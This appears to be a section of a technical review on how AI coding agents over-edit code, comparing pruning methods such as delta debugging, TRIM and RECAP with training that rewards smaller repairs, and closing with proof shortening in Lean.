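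In the greeting function, the versions of the code differ right after the first line. The model could write `return` next, which deletes the faulty line. It could write `if name.startswith("Mc")`, which begins a guard, or copy `name = name.title()`, which leaves the bug in place. Measuring the probability of each option over many real repairs would show how likely each version of the model is to delete the old code.

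If the pretrained model already tends to add guards where developers deleted code, pretraining is at least partly responsible. If this tendency first appears after preference tuning, or after reinforcement learning on tests, that stage is the more likely cause. The stages may also interact, because reinforcement learning can only reward what the model already does at least occasionally. A slight tendency from pretraining to add guards could become a strong one if code with guards keeps passing the tests.

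## Pruning edits afterwards and training models to make smaller ones

Better prompts reduce over-editing, but they depend on the user knowing what to ask for. Alternatively, a program can prune the patch after the model writes it, or developers can train the model to make smaller edits. Pruning works with any model, including commercial ones that outsiders can't retrain, but only training can make a model more likely to delete code it now leaves in place.

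### Delta debugging

The best-known pruning method is delta debugging, which Andreas Zeller introduced in 1999 to find which of many changes had broken a program. To prune a patch, delta debugging undoes part of it and runs the tests. If the tests still pass, that part stays out; otherwise it goes back in. The search starts with large parts, such as half the patch, and moves to smaller ones until removing any single remaining block would make the tests fail.

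Suppose a patch has eight blocks and only the fifth is needed. The tests still pass after undoing blocks 1 to 4 together, so one test run is enough to remove half the patch. Undoing 5 and 6 together fails, undoing 7 and 8 together passes, undoing 5 alone fails, and undoing 6 alone passes. This takes five test runs, compared with eight for testing each block separately.

Unlike necessity precision, the method can handle two blocks that each fix the same bug, because each removal is permanent. Once it removes one of them, it has to keep the other.

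Pruning a patch with delta debugging can undo useful deletions. If an agent deletes an obsolete function and no test covers the change, the tests also pass with the deletion undone, so pruning restores the function, which makes the patch smaller but the codebase larger. Pruning also can't remove old code that the agent never touched, because it can only undo the agent's own changes.

### Pruning without the benchmark's tests

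A benchmark's hidden tests aren't available for pruning in ordinary work, so Goel and colleagues tried three ways of cleaning up patches from SWE-bench Verified without them. They judged which blocks were needed by using the hidden tests and their own stricter check against the developer's version.

The simplest idea was to stop each agent as soon as all of its own tests passed. This only reduced the patches from 7,419 code blocks to 7,269, because the agents had already written most of the unneeded code by then.

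In a self-audit, each model had to justify every block of its finished patch, and the team dropped the blocks the model couldn't justify. The team also tried a simplified form of delta debugging that goes through the blocks one at a time. This method used the tests the agent had run while working, either alone or with the project's existing tests.

| Method | Unneeded blocks it removed | Removed blocks that were unneeded | Patches that still solved the task |
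|---|---|---|---|
| Self-audit | 35.5% | 65.7% | 98.2% |
| Pruning with the agent's tests | 66.5% | 39.6% | 86.6% |
| Pruning with the agent's and the project's tests | 67.3% | 46.3% | 89.1% |

Pruning with both sets of tests found nearly twice as much unneeded code as the self-audit, but more than half of the 863 blocks it removed were needed. Most of these mistakes involved behaviour that neither set of tests covered. Pruning also raised the average necessity precision from 0.936 to 0.975, but this overstates how well pruning worked, because the score counts only the blocks that remain and doesn't fall when pruning removes a needed block.

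A broken fix is usually worse than a few extra lines, so the self-audit is the safer choice, even though it misses almost two thirds of the unneeded code. It also works on nearly any patch, whereas the team could use tests to prune only 2,495 of 6,724 patches. The others either had no standalone test command or failed an initial check.

In the self-audit, the models chose fairly sensibly which blocks to drop. Among blocks that no hidden test required, they dropped 40.5% of those that changed something the developer had left alone, but only 14.7% of those that did something the developer's patch also did. It would be worth testing a combination that uses tests to find candidates for removal and lets the model veto each removal.

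### Undoing whole attempts first

Delta debugging can be slow when each test run takes a long time. *TRIM* (Mathai, Maniatis et al., 2026) speeds it up by using the record of the agent's work. It groups the agent's edits into rounds, each containing everything the agent changed between one test run and the next. It tries to undo whole rounds, then all the remaining edits to one file, then single edits. It keeps a removal only if the tests pass and the patch gets shorter.

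In one example, an agent fixing a memory leak in the Linux kernel changed 21 lines over three rounds. Only three of those lines were necessary, and they matched the developer's fix. TRIM could discard the first two rounds entirely and then remove two edits from the third.

The team tested TRIM on successful repairs of kernel crashes by four agents, and it removed between 17.9% and 32.9% of the changed lines, depending on the agent. On one agent's repairs, TRIM removed 32.9% and ordinary delta debugging removed 31.5%. But TRIM needed about half as many test runs (about 2,600, compared with 5,200), and each run took around 30 minutes.

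In this experiment, TRIM could test its deletions only with a script that reproduces the crash, so it could have removed code that mattered for other reasons. To check, the researchers confirmed that each patch stopped the crash and had a language model judge whether it was equivalent to the developer's. For the worst-affected agent, the share of bugs with a patch that passed both checks fell from 21.5% to 20.4%. The drop seems small partly because few of the patches were equivalent to begin with, and it amounts to about 6 of 115 good patches.

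Mathai and colleagues also asked a language model, usually Gemini 3 Flash, to shorten the patches itself. In its best setup for each agent, it removed 10.5% to 13.4% of the changed lines. Depending on the agent and the prompt, 3.8% to 44.9% of its attempts were invalid. Some of these brought the crash back, and others made the patch longer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did no better on the one agent they tried it with. The self-audit was much more reliable, possibly because it asked for a decision on each block instead of letting the model rewrite the patch.

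### Do leftovers come from the agent's search?

Mathai and colleagues blame the unneeded edits on how agents search for a fix. An agent makes an edit, finds that the tests still fail, tries something else, and never goes back to remove the first edit. That seems to contradict Goel and colleagues' finding that less than 4% of the unneeded code came from debugging steps.

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Mathai's team counts a failed attempt at a fix as part of the search, but Goel's team would label it as fixing or revising, not debugging. Even so, Goel's results give little support to the idea that abandoned attempts are the main source of unneeded code. The agents in that study rarely revised a fix, and the code they wrote while revising was unneeded only slightly more often than code from the first attempt (29% versus 25%).

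TRIM's results also suggest that abandoned attempts are only part of the explanation. Undoing whole rounds removed 5.6% to 17.4% of the changed lines, a third to two thirds of what the full procedure removed. The rest of the removable lines came from rounds that also contained necessary changes.

The agents differed too. TRIM's second experiment used 333 successful SWE-bench Verified runs by SWE-agent, an open-source agent program, with Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model. Pruning removed 63.5% of the changed lines, but half of the removed lines were in temporary scripts for reproducing the bug, and another 36% were in build and configuration files. In files that already existed, it removed only 20% of the changed lines. The newer agents that Goel's team studied almost always deleted such scripts themselves. The search therefore probably accounts for a good share of the leftovers from older agents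 and from bugs that take several attempts, but for little of what current agents leave behind on ordinary issues.

### A second model that rewrites the patch

Undoing edits can't simplify the code that remains. In *Refine After Generation*, Luo, Keung and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model to simplify it. Their system, RECAP, gives the model the bug report, the relevant code and the finished patch, and asks for a shorter patch. In one case, the original patch handled four security settings with four nearly identical "if" blocks, which RECAP replaced with a single loop.

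The team trained the model, Qwen3.5-27B, on pairs of long and short patches that do the same thing. They took some pairs from existing collections, but made most of them by having GPT-5.2 bloat developers' concise patches, for example with needless helper functions and special cases. They also included patches that were already concise, which the model should return unchanged. After supervised fine-tuning on these examples, they used preference tuning, with the developers' patches as the better answers and the model's own overlong attempts as the worse ones.

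The team applied RECAP to patches that four systems had written for the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. On average, the successful patches changed 242% more lines than the developers' patches before RECAP and 4% more after it.

| System | Extra changed lines, before | Extra changed lines, after | Tasks solved, before | Tasks solved, after | Working patches broken | Failing patches fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
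| SWE-agent | 691% | 25% | 333 | 357 | 19 | 43 |
| Moatless | 133% | 5% | 354 | 350 | 28 | 24 |
| OpenHands | 127% | −3% | 359 | 363 | 19 | 23 |
| Agentless | 18% | −10% | 254 | 258 | 27 | 31 |

SWE-agent's huge patches account for most of the 242% average. The line counts also include tests and temporary scripts. Goel's team found that most of the size difference between agents' and developers' patches disappears when test files are excluded, so some of RECAP's reduction may come from deleting tests that a reviewer would want to keep.

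RECAP broke 5% to 11% of the patches that had worked, but the number of solved tasks stayed about the same or rose because it also fixed some patches that had failed. Those fixes are repairs rather than pruning, and the model may have recognized some of these well-known tasks from its training. In another mode, RECAP kept a rewrite only if it passed the benchmark's own tests. This lost no solved tasks and gained 23 to 42, but the same tests determine whether a task counts as solved.

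The original systems solved an average of 325 tasks. The average fell to 293 when the untrained Qwen model rewrote their patches. Supervised fine-tuning lowered it further, to 276, because the model learned to cut but not when to stop. Preference tuning raised the average to 332 and made the patches even shorter. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a stronger model without this training, also shortened the patches when given the same material, but each system then solved 29 to 44 fewer tasks.

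### Adding deletions to the training data

Removing unneeded additions doesn't make a model any better at deleting. Ebrahimi and colleagues tried to improve deletion directly by adding examples of it to the training data for a 7-billion-parameter coding model. They trained the model twice from the same starting point with the same settings. The first run used only the usual 15.9 billion tokens of code. The second added 12,821 deletion examples, which made up about 0.7% of its training tokens. Of these examples, 10,000 were edits to single files and 2,821 were repairs across a whole project.

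| Result | Usual training | With deletion examples |
|---|---|---|
| CanItDelete: correct deletion | 6.5% | 13.7% |
| CanItDelete: incomplete deletion | 80.4% | 66.5% |
| CanItDelete: whole target removed, but with an invalid edit | 13.1% | 19.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified: tasks solved | 25.4% | 30.7% |
| CanItEdit: requested edits done correctly | 44.3% | 45.7% |
| EditBench: requested edits done correctly | 39.3% | 39.1% |

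Incomplete deletion fell by 13.9 percentage points. About half of those cases became correct answers, and the other half became invalid edits, mostly over-deletion, which rose from 10.6% to 16.8% of all tasks.

The researchers conclude that the model learned to finish deletions but not where to stop. However, it also had more chances to delete too much, because it removed the whole target in 33.5% of tasks after the extra training, up from 19.6% before. Among those tasks, the share with an invalid edit fell from 67% to 59%. The extra training therefore doesn't seem to have made the model more error-prone when it removed the whole target, though most of these tasks still had an invalid edit.

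The gain on SWE-bench Verified is surprisingly large for so little data, but the deletions may not explain all of it. The added examples included repairs across whole projects, which is what that benchmark tests. A third version of the model, trained on the same number of ordinary repairs, would have shown how much of the gain came from practice at repair. The idea is promising, but it was tested on a single model at one size, with one training run per version, so the result doesn't show how well it would work on a large commercial model.

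### Rewarding small repairs

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, to make smaller repairs. They damaged working programs, as they had for their benchmark, but this time made up to ten changes to each. The 4,141 training programs contained the same types of fault as the benchmark. The test programs contained either those types or 20 new types.

They compared four kinds of training. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning used the known fixes as examples. In a variant, the model wrote eight repairs of each program and learned from the three smallest that worked. Preference tuning taught the model to prefer its smallest working repair to its largest. In reinforcement learning, the model wrote 16 repairs and received a reward for each. If $e$ is the excess edit distance of a repair, the reward was

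$$r = \begin{cases} 0.1 - e & \text{if the repair passes the tests} \\ -0.2 & \text{if it fails.} \end{cases}$$

A working repair with an excess of 0.02 earns 0.08, and one with an excess of 0.25 earns −0.15. A working repair with an excess above 0.3 earns less than a broken one.

| Training | Repaired, familiar faults | Repaired, new faults | Excess distance, new faults | Change in general coding score |
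|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, known fixes | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | −14.9 points |
| Supervised, model's smallest repairs | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | −6.9 points |
| Preference tuning | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | −4.6 points |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | +0.6 points |

Supervised fine-tuning on the known fixes gave excellent results on familiar faults but poor results on new ones. The model had apparently learned to reverse particular kinds of damage rather than to repair code with few changes. Its edits on new faults were tiny, but this doesn't make up for the poor results, because edit size was measured only on the 45.8% of repairs that worked. The model also got much worse at writing new programs, as measured by the general coding score.

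The other three methods repaired about the same number of programs with new faults, but reinforcement learning made the smallest edits of the three and did not harm general coding ability. Its advantage remained when the team gave it only as many attempts per program as the other methods.

The penalty on edit size was essential. When the reward depended only on passing the tests, the excess on new faults was 0.189, nearly four times as high, and the model repaired slightly fewer programs (73.5%). A reward for small edits alone did almost as well as the full reward, with 77.5% repaired and an excess of 0.070. An edit close to the known fix is usually correct in these tasks, which makes this result less surprising. Adding a penalty for complexity raised the excess to 0.151.

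Making smaller edits also required little change to the model. The team repeated the training with an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a model while its original weights stay fixed. The smallest adapter left an excess of 0.166, but the largest they tried reached 0.051 and repaired 79.7% of the programs, about the same as training the whole model. Zhu and colleagues take this to suggest that minimal editing is mostly a preference rather than a new skill, which is consistent with the finding that adding one sentence to the prompt already reduces over-editing.

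The training also reduced excess editing on real bugs in another language. On bugs from Java projects that developers had fixed within a single method, the model's excess fell from 0.114 to 0.060, and that of a model with 14 billion parameters fell from 0.105 to 0.074. But the smaller model repaired only about 7% of these bugs and the larger one about 15%, with or without the training, so little can be concluded about bugs that are hard for small models.

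A penalty on edit size could also teach a model to leave obsolete code in place, because removing it makes the edit larger. The known fixes in these experiments rarely require deleting much, so the training would not have corrected this. Running CanItDelete before and after the training would show whether it happens.

### Rewarding small repairs without a known fix

Zhu's reward requires a known fix for every bug, which real bugs don't come with. *QiMeng-PRepair* avoids this by comparing the model's repairs with each other. For each faulty program, the model writes a group of repairs. If too few of them work, every working repair gets the full reward of 1, so the model can concentrate on fixing the bug. Once the share of working repairs reaches a threshold, the larger ones lose part of their reward:

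$$r_i = 1 - \beta\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{c_i - \bar{c}}{s}\right)$$

Here $c_i$ is the edit cost of repair $i$, $\bar{c}$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the edit cost among the working repairs, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Repairs that fail get no reward.

Suppose three repairs work, two that each change 10% of the program and one that changes 40%. With $\beta = 0.5$, the two small repairs each get a reward of about 0.84 and the large one gets about 0.60. As long as $\beta$ is below 1, a large repair that works always scores higher than one that fails, which isn't true of Zhu's reward.

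This largely solved the problem the same researchers had found with rewarding only correctness. As before, a repair counts as small if it works and changes no more lines than the known fix.

| Model and language | Correct, correctness reward | Correct, edit-aware reward | Small and correct, correctness reward | Small and correct, edit-aware reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, Python | 80.5% | 79.1% | 34.3% | 68.0% |
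| 7B, Python | 89.8% | 91.2% | 47.4% | 81.6% |
| 3B, Verilog | 47.9% | 52.6% | 18.6% | 37.4% |
| 7B, Verilog | 68.4% | 68.7% | 8.5% | 68.1% |

The models made far more small repairs, and their accuracy was about the same or better. The 7B model's improvement on Verilog, from 8.5% to 68.1%, is probably the least representative result, because the Verilog test programs came from the same collection as the training programs.

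The training may also have reduced the variety of the models' answers. With ten attempts at each Python bug, the untrained 3B model fixed 86.5% of the bugs at least once, while the version trained with the edit-aware reward fixed 81.1%. This drop matters to anyone who generates many patches and picks the best.

Small edits can be faster to generate as well as easier to review. When most of the output repeats the input, a program can copy stretches of the old code as a draft and have the model check many tokens at once, which is faster than generating them one by one. The fewer changes the model makes, the more of the draft it can accept.

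### From single functions to whole repositories

Two other methods have similar aims. AdaPatcher (2025) locates the bug using a record of the program's execution, then uses preference tuning to favour repairs that keep more of the original lines. PAFT (preservation-aware fine-tuning, 2026) trains repair models to preserve existing code. Goel and colleagues count it among the methods that reduce over-editing in single functions.

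Zhu and colleagues tried AdaPatcher's preference stage on their own tasks. It repaired 71.8% of the programs with new faults and had an excess of 0.064, both somewhat worse than reinforcement learning. This wasn't a test of the complete method, because they had no records of the programs running and left out the stage that locates the bug.

These methods have done badly so far on whole repositories. Luo and colleagues gave AdaPatcher and PRepair the same bug reports and code as the four systems in their experiment. Depending on the system, AdaPatcher solved 50 to 89 fewer tasks than the system's own patches did, and PRepair solved 49 to 102 fewer. The patches from AdaPatcher and PRepair were still up to 462% larger than the developers'.

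Luo's team explains that both methods were trained on single functions, where the bug must be somewhere in the few lines shown. In a repository, the model may have to choose among many files and change several of them together. A model that has learned to edit as little as possible may then fix only part of the bug.

The comparison also favored RECAP, which started from a stronger system's patch that was often already correct, while AdaPatcher and PRepair had to repair each bug from scratch. The result supports having a strong model find the fix and a smaller one shorten it, but it doesn't show that rewarding small edits would fail when training a large coding agent on whole repositories.

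### Shortening proofs that a computer can check

Most difficulties with pruning code come from weak tests, a problem formal proofs don't have. In Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs, a program checks every step, so a shortened proof that passes is certain to prove the same theorem.

Models trained to write such proofs are usually rewarded only for correctness, and their proofs can be extremely long. *ProofOptimizer* (Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof of one 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problem that runs to 4,357 lines, 16 times as long as the ordinary written proof. Training that rewarded only correct repairs had a similar result.

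A model with 7 billion parameters was trained to shorten proofs without human examples. In one method, the model wrote four shorter versions of each of 145,000 proofs, and a proof checker discarded the invalid ones. The model then learned from the shortest valid version if it was at least 20% shorter than the original, and the process repeated. In another method, reinforcement learning rewarded the model for the fraction of the proof it removed, as long as the result was valid.

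The table shows the average reduction on two sets of competition problems, miniF2F and the harder PutnamBench.

| Method | miniF2F, one attempt | miniF2F, best of 32 | PutnamBench, one attempt | PutnamBench, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no special training | 24.3% | 57.2% | 5.5% | 18.0% |
| Learning from its own shortest proofs | 49.0% | 72.3% | 8.2% | 26.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 63.6% | 70.9% | 14.9% | 21.1% |

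The version trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt per proof, but its attempts were so similar that the other version did better with 32. Over eight rounds of shortening its own best result, the other version cut the length of proofs by an average of 87.9% on miniF2F and 57.2% on PutnamBench. This took more than 2,400 attempts per proof, which is practical only because the checker can reject the bad ones automatically.

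Most of the shortened proofs also ran faster, but some ran much slower because the model had replaced an efficient argument with a short command that tries every case. When the team rewarded low computing effort instead of brevity, none of the miniF2F proofs became slower, and they were only slightly longer. People still have to choose what to reward besides validity, which a checker can guarantee.

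A model trained on the shortened proofs scored about 2% higher on miniF2F than one trained on the original versions. This mildly supports Goel and colleagues' recommendation to remove unneeded blocks from successful agent runs before using the runs to train new models.

Training may account for less of these reductions than it seems to. *LeanPolish* (Bourigault, 2026) describes a program that uses fixed rules to delete unused facts and replace long arguments with single commands, checking every edit. Of the edits it found, 51.6% were deletions. One pass shortened AI-written proofs on miniF2F by 19.7%, but shortened files from Lean's main library, which people write and review, by only 0.27%. Running the program repeatedly raised the reduction on miniF2F to 27.5%, more than any combination of the program and a language model that Bourigault tried on miniF2F.

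Bourigault also trained language models on the program's edits, and they achieved at least 92% of its savings at the places where it had found something to change. But about 40% of those places needed only a deletion, and a marker in the prompt showed this. Where a replacement was needed, trained models succeeded in 42% to 79% of cases and untrained ones in at most 18%, so the trained models had learned more than when to delete. On complete proofs, though, an untrained model with the same search and checking often did as well as a trained one. Training helped most clearly when models rewrote whole proofs, raising the average reduction from 2.8% to 5.5%, but the sample was only 19 proofs.
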